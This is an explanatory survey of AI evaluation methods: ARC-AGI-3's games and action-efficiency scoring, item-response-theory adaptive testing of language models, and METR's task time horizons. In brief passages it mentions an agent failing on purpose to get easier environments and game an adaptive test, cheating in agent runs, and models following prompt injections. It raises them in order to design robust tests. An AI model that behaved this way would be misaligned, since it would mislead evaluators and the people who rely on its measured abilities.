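This check is lenient. If two games each need 200 lines of code, the designers would reject the pair only if 200 lines were enough for both. Two games that shared half their code would need 300 lines together and would pass. The check therefore catches near-copies, but it doesn't guarantee that every game requires mostly new ideas.

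Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers consider it a mistake to build a game around a single mechanic that only gets bigger.

The designers also check that players are unlikely to win by luck. Automated players press random keys for up to a million steps, and they must not win any level after the tutorial. Other software maps the states that a level can reach and estimates how often random play would win, which can be at most 1 in 10,000 attempts. The limits are looser for tutorial levels. For example, random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

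*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) nevertheless reports that trivial strategies, such as repeating one action, solve all 25 public games. This is hard to reconcile with the million-step checks, and Liew's own random player solved none of the five games it tried. A software flaw seems to explain some of the shortcuts. Even if Liew is right, the problem is minor because the Foundation never uses the public games for official scores. Anyone could get 100% on those games by replaying a human solution.

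Official scores come from held-out games. The Foundation uses 55 of them to test models through companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps another 55 for its competition. The held-out games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the earlier versions.

### What people can do

To calibrate the games, the Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They got one attempt at each game and were prompted to stop after 20 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the about ten people who tried it completed every level.

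As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans can solve 100% of the tasks is about the group, and individuals do much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) lists results for the public games, which are the easy ones. The results total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Another four completed eight of bp35's nine levels.

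Some of those failures were probably due to impatience. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within about six minutes, long before the time limit, and a participant who gave up on a hard game could earn the $5 on an easier one. The Foundation excluded sessions in which people raced through games with little effort, but couldn't exclude everyone who was slightly bored. The 42% therefore probably understates what the paid volunteers could have done.

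### The scoring rule

The official score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. Only moves in the game count as actions, not the reasoning between them. Under the current rule in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, evaluators rank the people who completed each level by how few actions they took and use the middle person's count as the human baseline. If the number of people is even, they use the higher of the middle two counts.

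Let $h_l$ be the baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ the number of actions the agent took. The level's score is then

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

and a level that the agent didn't complete scores zero. With a human baseline of 10 actions, this gives:

| Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 115% (the cap) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 13 | 59% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
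| 100 | 1% |

Without the square, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would get half marks, which the Foundation considers too generous. The last row is mostly theoretical, because official runs stop an agent at five times the human count on a level. An agent heading for 100 actions would be stopped at 50 and score zero.

The score for a whole game is a weighted average of its level scores, with the level's number as its weight. In a game with six levels, the tutorial counts for 1/21 of the score and the final level for 6/21. There is also a ceiling for agents that don't finish. If $n$ is the number of levels and $k$ the number completed, the game's score is

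$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

An agent that completes five of a game's six levels can score at most 15/21, or 71%, however well it plays them. The total score is the unweighted average over all games.

This score is easy to misread because agents with different abilities can get the same one. Suppose an agent completes every level of every game but always takes 1.26 times as many actions as the human baseline. Its score is $1/1.26^2$, about 63%. Another agent could also score 63% by matching the baseline exactly in 63% of the games and failing the tutorial in all the others. Only the first agent can learn every game in the set, and reporting the share of completed levels beside the score would show this difference.

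The scoring rule has changed since the launch. At first, the baseline was the second-best person on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize found that on at least one level an unlucky early choice put the lowest action count out of reach, so a strong baseline made luck matter too much. The cap also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median and raised the cap. Its changelog showed no later scoring change as of November.

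ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point, but the effect on a single level can be much larger. If five people take 20, 24, 30, 41 and 55 actions, an agent that takes 30 scores 64% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

It is still unclear whether level scores are capped at 1.15 or 1.32. The equation in the Foundation's technical report limits the ratio of human to agent actions to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 1.32. But the report's text and the current documentation both give the maximum as 115%, so the Foundation probably intends 1.15. An agent that beats the human baseline by a wide margin on the first five levels of a six-level game, but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the last, scores 89% with a cap of 1.15 and 100% with a cap of 1.32.

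The human baseline is weakest on the last levels of hard games, because it includes only people who completed the level, and few get that far. In the public game sp80, two of 12 people finished the last level, so the "median" human there is the slower of the two. The score for that level, which has the greatest weight, therefore depends on one person's action count.

### Are few actions a sign of good reasoning?

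When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model, at 0.50%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, although such scores depend heavily on the harness. The benchmark can still rank weaker models, such as Grok 4.7 at 10.05%, but it is now of little use for comparing the strongest.

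ARC-AGI-3's designers had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems, since even a system that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) instead reports that, in one configuration, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Most of that margin doesn't affect the score, because an agent reaches the scoring cap with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

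ARC Prize also noticed that leading models tend either to fail a game or, once they understand its mechanics, to play it about as efficiently as people do. If so, counting completed levels would rank these models in much the same order, and the efficiency term would mainly penalize brute-force search, as it was designed to do.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, object to defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency. An action count doesn't show what a system learned, whether it could use the knowledge elsewhere, or whether it changed its mind for the right reason. Suppose two agents each fail to open a door twice and succeed on the third attempt. They get the same score, even if one noticed that the door responds to the colour of the block the agent carries and the other only guessed. The agent that guessed should do worse on later levels that use the same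 mechanic, so a whole game is better evidence than a single level, but the score still doesn't show when an agent understood the mechanic.

RHAE also does not separate learning the rules from planning a route. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, a harness in which a language model writes its theory of the game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to search for a good sequence of moves. On the fifth level of ls20, Schema took 65 actions. Without the search tools, the agent took 233, even though its program correctly reproduced all 252 earlier moves when it entered the level. The agent apparently knew most of what it needed and still took 3.6 times as many actions. If 65 had been the human baseline, the agent without search tools would have scored about 8%.

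Searching inside the program uses no actions. With Claude Fable 5, Schema finished all 25 public games using 57% of the human action total. People can think ahead too, but nobody can work through thousands of positions in their head, so this rule gives a large advantage to an agent that replaces trial and error with computation. The Foundation could have counted time, computation or risk, and it openly calls its decision to combine them all into one number "opinionated".

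Whether GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than people depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or money. The model was more efficient in actions, but its best run on 55 held-out games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses, so the model was about 27 times as expensive. This gap may not last, because AI prices fall quickly.

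There is still a good case for counting actions. Outside games, trying something can break equipment or take up a week in the laboratory, while thinking first uses comparatively few resources. A system that needs few experiments is useful even if it thinks for a long time before each one. RHAE is a reasonable measure of how little trial and error a system needs. Chollet's definition is broader because it also counts what the system knew beforehand, which RHAE doesn't measure. The designers try to control for prior knowledge by restricting what the games require, but a model trained on thousands of similar games would still start with an advantage.

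### Changing a familiar environment

Another design changes an environment that the system already knows. *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) describes several examples. Science Birds, based on the video game Angry Birds, adds a new mechanic or concept to the game. Other researchers have made similar changes to Monopoly and to CartPole3D, a version of a classic exercise in balancing a pole on a cart. In Obstacle Tower, the changes build on one another, so the agent may have to reach new intermediate goals before the final one.

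Researchers test AI systems in unfamiliar environments to check for brittleness, the tendency of a highly skilled system to fail when something small changes. Pereyda and Holder give the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota at a superhuman level under fixed conditions. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people found simple tricks that beat it, and it couldn't adapt as a human player would.

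An evaluator can reverse the effect of one object partway through a test and measure how far the agent's performance falls and how quickly it recovers. For example, its win rate might drop from 90% to 40% and take 50 games to recover. The agent's earlier performance provides the comparison, so the test doesn't need a human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 largely leaves out this kind of change, because later levels of its games mostly add to what the player has learned instead of making some of it wrong. An agent that forms habits quickly can still be slow to drop them, as happened in Turn Bench when its battle games reversed the creatures' strengths.

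A simple before-and-after test can still mislead, because an agent that behaves erratically whenever anything changes might stumble on the new solution and look adaptable. Kim and Kim propose a more careful version, in which the evaluator copies the agent's situation at some point in the task and continues it in several branches. In one branch, the agent receives evidence that contradicts its current theory. In the others, it receives confirming evidence, irrelevant evidence, or nothing new. A good reasoner should revise the mistaken part of its theory in the first branch and carry on as before in the rest. The evaluator gives every branch the same computing budget, so that a success due to extra guesses isn't mistaken for better reasoning.

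Zeng and colleagues recorded the kind of failure such a test should catch. When they removed the step in which Schema compares each prediction with what happens, the agent assumed on one level of ls20 that it could reuse the refuelling stations. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that its model was wrong, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

These designs are limited by their narrow scope. Pereyda and Holder point out that an agent's success on altered versions of Angry Birds doesn't show whether it could learn Monopoly. They propose measuring how complex each test domain is and how much it differs from the others, then giving an agent more credit for covering a wide range. So far they have tried this only on simple domains. ARC-AGI-3's program-length check has a similar purpose, but it only screens out pairs of games that are too alike and doesn't measure how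 varied the whole set is.

### How much novelty fits in a grid?

All 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 use the same grid, the same few controls and the same sequence of levels. The player can be sure that each game can be won and that the tutorial will be easy. A person who starts a new job or moves to a foreign country has no such assurance. ARC Prize concedes that the benchmark has a "tightly bounded scope" and that its games are deterministic, with fixed goals.

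Determinism makes learning much easier. If the same action in the same situation always has the same result, one wrong prediction is enough to refute a theory. Schema relies on this by requiring its program to match the entire history of the game exactly. That standard would be useless for a machine that jams at random one time in five, because even a correct theory would get some results wrong. An agent would have to repeat its experiments and judge whether a failure was due to chance, an ability that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

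Because the games share a format, developers can also generate huge numbers of similar ones for training, and a new game may then be much less unfamiliar to a model that has practised on them than to a person. The Foundation tries to discount results from systems built or trained for its games, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models. It suspects that this kind of practice, deliberate or not, inflated scores on the two earlier versions.

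Testing a model on a different kind of unfamiliar game can show whether its skill is specific to coloured grids. DiG-bench, from August 2026, uses short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. Zeng and colleagues describe one game in which the player asks whether chosen strings satisfy a hidden rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at its highest reasoning setting with a basic harness, and 11 at a medium setting.

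The 19 wins are evidence that the model's ability extends beyond grids, and they weaken the objection that ARC-AGI-3 measures only skill at one format. They don't address the complaint about fixed goals, because DiG-bench also has hidden rules and a definite way to win. According to Faisal, the Foundation is aiming for early 2027 for ARC-AGI-4, whose tasks will require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. Those tasks will be harder to score because there may be no human action count to divide by.

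## Tests that choose each question from earlier answers

In an oral exam, examiners usually ask a harder question after a good answer and an easier one after a poor answer. Computerized adaptive testing, which some nursing and medical licensing exams already use, makes the same choice by calculation. In this other kind of adaptive challenge for AI systems, the questions may be ordinary, but software picks them to suit each system's level, so two systems can take the same test and see almost none of the same questions.

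### Ability and difficulty on one scale

When two systems answer different questions, nobody can compare their percentages directly, because 70% on hard questions may be better than 90% on easy ones. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions, or items, on one scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

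$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, defined as the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, $a$, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. A system one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if $a = 1$ and 88% of the time if $a = 2$. Test designers usually set the scale so that 0 is the average ability in a reference group and one unit is that group's standard deviation.

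Evaluators have to estimate $a$ and $b$ from the answers of many earlier test-takers, a step called calibration. If weak test-takers get an item right about as often as strong ones, its discrimination is close to zero, and the answer key may well be wrong.

The value of asking an item depends on its Fisher information, which measures how much the answer should narrow down the ability estimate:

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

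Suppose the current estimate is $\theta = 1$ and three items are available, all with $a = 1$:

| Difficulty $b$ | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.045 |

The middle item gives more than five times as much information as either of the others, because the system will almost certainly get the easy item right and the hard one wrong. The formula squares discrimination, so a well-matched item with $a = 2$ gives four times as much information as one with $a = 1$. But the $a = 2$ item is useful over a narrower range. Three units away from the system's ability, its information drops to about 0.01, less than that of the $a = 1$ item at the same distance.

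Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires a total of about 11.1. With $a = 1$, that takes 45 perfectly matched items, or 246 items that are three units too easy.

### The loop

An adaptive test repeats a few steps:

1. Start from a provisional ability, usually 0.
2. Pick the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
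3. Mark the answer right or wrong.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
5. Stop if the standard error has reached the target. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

In step 4, the software finds the ability that best explains the answers. After one correct answer, the best explanation would be infinite ability, so the software also assumes from the start that extreme abilities are unlikely. If it assumes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a correct answer to an item with $b = 0$ and $a = 1$ moves the estimate from 0 to 0.40. The next item should have a difficulty near 0.40. A correct answer to it raises the estimate to 0.74, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.07. Later answers move the estimate less because each is weighed against more earlier evidence.

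### The anytime intelligence test

Calibrating difficulty requires a population of earlier test-takers, which is awkward if the test is meant for any possible machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed deriving difficulty from theory instead. Like Legg and Hutter, they tested an agent in many environments that give rewards, but they ranked the environments by a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity and let the test move up or down the ranking.

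Their test begins with the simplest environments and gives the agent one microsecond in each. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that random behaviour earns 0 on average. After each environment, the software multiplies the complexity level by one plus half the average reward. An agent at level 8 that earns 0.5 goes up to level 10, and one that earns −0.5 goes down to level 6. The time allowed grows by half every round, and no environment is repeated. The evaluator can stop the test at any moment, which is why it is called "anytime", and the score is the average reward so far. The score also reflects difficulty, because rewards determine the level and their sum roughly tracks the logarithm of the level reached.

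Tying how far the difficulty changes to the reward also discourages an agent from failing on purpose to get easier environments. If any failure lowered the difficulty by a full level, the agent could earn nearly 1 in an easy environment, deliberately lose 0.01 in the next, harder one, and repeat this indefinitely. Under Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's rule, a large drop in difficulty requires large negative rewards, which count towards the score.

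Slow agents score badly at first. An agent that needs a full second per action can do nothing in the first 35 rounds. Those rounds take only about three seconds in total, but each adds a zero to the agent's average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore also described a version that counts actions instead of time, and suggested running both versions to distinguish slow agents from unintelligent ones.

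Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tested a simplified version on 20 people and on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. Players moved among three to nine cells and had to work out which of two moving objects left rewards and which left penalties. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They had tuned the algorithm for such environments, which helped it. The trial also used a fixed series of seven environments, so it did not test the adaptive part. The results do cast doubt on the environments, and choosing among them adaptively would not help if they measure the wrong thing.

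### How many questions a language model needs

Recent adaptive tests of language models use calibration again, because thousands of models have now answered the same public benchmarks. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the results of 102 models to calibrate six benchmarks. They then tested each of six other models at 61 to 94 points during its main phase of training.

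To find out which part of the method helps, they compared three ways of scoring a model. The first counted correct answers on random items, the second estimated ability from random items, and the full method estimated ability from adaptively chosen items. Rank error in the table is the average gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another meant to test the same ability. Fluctuation is roughly the total up-and-down movement of the training curve divided by its net change. Lower values are better for both.

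| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Chosen items, ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, choosing them adaptively hardly improves the ranking but still halves the fluctuation. Adaptive selection is therefore more useful for checking whether a model is still improving during training than for ranking models.

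Even 50 adaptively chosen items gave better results on these measures than accuracy on the full benchmarks. Fewer questions can work better because some questions, such as mislabelled ones, make the results worse. Random samples of 100 items from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while adaptively chosen samples of the same size contained 0.01. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, so the information formula almost never selects them.

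The number of questions needed also varies. Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing once they reached a set precision. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing plausible continuations, one model needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a system that evaluates finished models and uses more than 3,000 of them for calibration and testing. It adds a third parameter to the statistical model for the chance that a weak system gets an item right, for example by guessing. On HellaSwag, ATLAS needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 by 0.157 on average, and the accuracy reconstructed from its estimates was off by 2.0 percentage points. On WinoGrande, the accuracy error was 4.8 points with 70 items. Errors of this size are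 small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but too large to rank close competitors.

Ability estimates can also separate models with equal scores. Two models scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, but their ability estimates under ATLAS's calibration were 1.2 and 0.6. Li and colleagues explain that the first did better on hard items, which were also more discriminating. In the two-parameter model, when two systems answer the same items, which one gets the higher estimate depends only on the discriminations of the items each got right, not on how difficult those items were.

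Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 models on 2,815 questions from a Chinese exam for medical students. Each model answered every question and also took an adaptive test, which stopped when the standard error of the ability estimate reached about 0.3. The adaptive tests averaged 37 questions and eight minutes, compared with almost seven hours for the full set. The ability estimates from the two methods correlated at 0.988 and ranked the models identically.

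This agreement is suspiciously good. The typical difference between the two estimates was 0.15, half the standard error at which the tests stopped. Six models had full-bank abilities between 0.93 and 0.99, far too close for such a short test to separate reliably, yet it ranked them in the same order as the full bank. The reduction in questions is credible, but the perfect match in ranking needs independent replication.

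The largest saving comes from safety testing, where "ability" means a tendency to respond safely. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) needed only six of the 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench 2024 to rank ten models with an agreement of 0.91, where 1 means identical order. This is less impressive than it sounds, because swapping first place with second, third with fourth and so on down the list would still give an agreement of 0.94.

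Headline savings of 98% or 99% also overstate the benefit of adaptive selection, because most of the saving comes from asking fewer questions, which a random sample can do too. On HellaSwag, a random sample of 100 items estimated accuracy with an error of 2.4 points, compared with 2.0 for ATLAS using 41 items. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, 100 random items did slightly better than ATLAS's 48, with an error of 2.1 points compared with 2.3. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, 58 adaptively chosen items were as reliable as 89 random ones. Adaptive selection therefore saves perhaps a third to a half of the questions a sensible random sample would need.

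Adaptive testing sometimes doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, Spagliardi and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.90 with about 556 random questions, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 after 3,000. Calibration also requires many models to answer the full set first, so for a single evaluation it is simpler to run the whole benchmark.

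Adaptive testing's advantage over random sampling is clearest at the top of the scale, where few items are hard enough to tell strong models apart. In Zheng and colleagues' medical test, OpenAI's o1 ranked first on the full question bank but third when they used random samples.

### A bank that is too easy

An adaptive test can only choose from the questions in its bank. The hardest question in the medical bank had a difficulty of 1.44, and the three best models had abilities above 2. They needed about 70 questions each, compared with 23 for models near the middle of the scale. A system should get about half of well-matched questions right, but o1 got 90% right on its adaptive test because the software had run out of questions that were hard enough.

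If a system answers every question correctly, its answers set only a lower limit on its ability, and its score depends on the software's starting assumption about extreme abilities. New hard questions help only after calibration, which requires test-takers who can solve some of them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every question no calibration model solved gets the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model would reach these questions quickly, and their difficulty ratings wouldn't show which were harder.

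Spreading the scores out doesn't solve this. When Spagliardi and colleagues applied item response theory to 1,000 hostile prompts from Anthropic, 67 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of them, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model at 95.7% and one at 99.9% differ by 42 safe responses. The ability scale stretches that difference without adding new evidence.

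Calibration also goes out of date. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, on models released before May 2024. Under the strictest stopping rule, the average ability error was 0.126 for later models, compared with 0.084 in a random split. Evaluators would need to regularly recalibrate a question bank for leading models and link its older scores to the new scale.

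### Leaked items

A leaked question affects the score more in a short test, because one item is 2.7% of a 37-item test but less than 0.04% of the medical bank. Adaptive testing also tends to reuse the same items, because it selects those with high discrimination most often. In Hofmann and colleagues' method, the first item is always the same. A developer who saw a few sessions would be able to predict many of the questions in later ones.

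Choosing each question from earlier answers gives some protection against leaked items. If a weak model gets a leaked hard item right, the software offers more hard items, and the model fails the ones that haven't leaked. This works when leaks are rare, but not when a model has memorised most of the hard items in the bank.

ATLAS chooses at random among the five most informative items, and Li and colleagues report that no item appeared in more than 12% of tests. This limits how often each item is exposed, but the items come from public benchmarks, so models may have seen all of them in training. Zheng and colleagues' bank was not public. But to check the short test against the full one, they had to put all 2,815 questions to every model, including commercial models that run on companies' servers, which made the bank less secret.

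### Hard for whom?

The method assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Zheng and colleagues took that order from more than 40,000 medical students, but a question most students miss may not be hard for a language model. They treat a model's score as an index of performance on this question bank and don't claim that it measures a human-like trait. The scores of 34 models correlated at about 0.83 with their results on open-ended medical questions, so the general ranking seems sound even if the difficulty of many individual items is wrong.

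The 2011 trial suggests that using theoretical difficulty doesn't avoid the problem. Both Q-learning and people tended to earn lower rewards in more complex environments, but the correlation between complexity and reward was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

For language models, the order of questions by difficulty can change with the language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 48.3% of items in MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For MMLU, the figure was 31.8% on average and 69% in Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. An adaptive test that used English difficulties for Swahili questions would often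 pick the wrong items and misjudge the model's ability from its answers.

Adaptive tests have a worse problem with systems whose abilities are uneven. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models may pass complex medical questions and miss basic ones that matter for safety. Once a model's estimated ability reaches 2, an item with a difficulty of −2 has an information value of about 0.018, one fourteenth that of a well-matched item, so the software will practically never ask it. The test is efficient because it assumes that a model that can answer hard questions can also answer easy ones, which is false for a system with gaps in the basics. Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's set of simple everyday prompts, covers the kind of question that an adaptive test would skip. An evaluator could set aside part of each test for easy items chosen at random, although this would make the test less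 efficient.

### One scale for an uneven system

The formula has a single $\theta$, as if one quantity explained success on every item. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one scale to all six of their benchmarks, the estimated ability of a model called Amber-6.7B on TruthfulQA rose during training, even though its accuracy on those questions fell. The fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general upward trend, which hid that the model was becoming less truthful. The same problem can arise when researchers use these statistics to link whole benchmarks.

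Hofmann and colleagues therefore gave each benchmark its own scale. For a cognitive profile, the equivalent is a separate adaptive test for each ability. Ten tests of 40 items would still total only 400 questions. But a model's performance can also vary within a single ability, as GPT-5's did in auditory processing. Safety has the same problem. Spagliardi and colleagues note that a model may refuse direct requests for harmful help but still follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection.

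Li and colleagues recommend content balancing, which requires the software to cover every topic even when another item would be more informative. Statisticians can also fit models that estimate several abilities at once. Hofmann and colleagues tried models with two to five abilities per benchmark, but these did not consistently fit the data better than a model with one ability.

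## Long tasks, retention across sessions and repeated measurement

Unlike adaptive tests, which measure a system at one moment, longitudinal tests account for time. Evaluators use "longitudinal" for three largely unrelated measurements: how long a task a system can complete, how much it retains from one session to the next, and how scores change when successive models take the same tests. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. For example, an agent that finishes a day's programming work may have no record of it the next morning.

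### METR's time horizon

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from earlier test-takers' answers. METR, a research nonprofit, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Its main attraction is that four hours of work is easier to picture than an ability score of 1.2, which has no meaning without its reference group.

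METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them. METR pays professionals, who average about five years of experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

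METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its equation, which one can rearrange as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $p$ is the system's chance of completing it, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. When $t$ equals $h$, the right side is zero and the chance is 50%. Doubling the task's length lowers the log-odds of completion by $\beta$.

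Suppose a system has a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is three halvings shorter than the horizon, so the logarithm of the odds of success is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which gives odds of about 6 to 1, or 86%. A 64-hour task is three doublings longer, so the odds fall to about 1 to 6, or 14%.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
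| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 14% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate (METR, 2026). For this system, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 37 minutes and the 99% horizon is under two and a half minutes. The slope in the example is realistic. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quoted horizons for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 0.56. The headline 50% horizon is therefore of little use to someone who plans to use an agent's work without checking it.

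METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would be very hard to measure. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect system would fail 2% of the time, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

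A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that an agent completes every time with tasks that it fails every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed third, so a user gains more from knowing which kinds of task it can do than from repeated attempts.

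### Human hours as a measure of difficulty

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A series of short tasks also does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

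METR's task times also come from professionals who are new to the project, like a freelance contractor on the first day. Someone who had worked on it for years might finish much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and found that the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer aren't much harder for the AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's logarithmic chart. Outside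 the flat range, the assumption held fairly well.

The human times are uncertain too. METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under various assumptions about these times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

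The rate of growth was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too short by half, every horizon is also too short by half, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the times for those tasks too short by more than the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test this without further data from METR.

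### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks in the suite, and the estimates became very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12 hours literally, and Understanding AI quotes her colleague David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

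The interval is so wide because tasks that a system nearly always completes provide little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Suppose the suite has ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. If the slope is 0.6, a system with a horizon of 5.3 hours would complete about three of them, one with a horizon of 12 hours about four, and one with a horizon of 66 hours about eight. The difference between three and four could easily be luck. The medical question bank that was too easy for the best language models had the same problem, but writing a harder exam question is much cheaper than building a task that takes an expert a week and then paying several experts to do it.

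METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1. Only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times (METR, 2026), so the long end of the scale depended mostly on estimates of how long the work would take. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

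The overall trend is more certain than the latest data points. Across all the models, the horizon doubled about every 196 days with both the old and the new suite, or grew roughly 3.6 times a year. Recent models have improved faster than this. In January, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was more than halfway to that figure.

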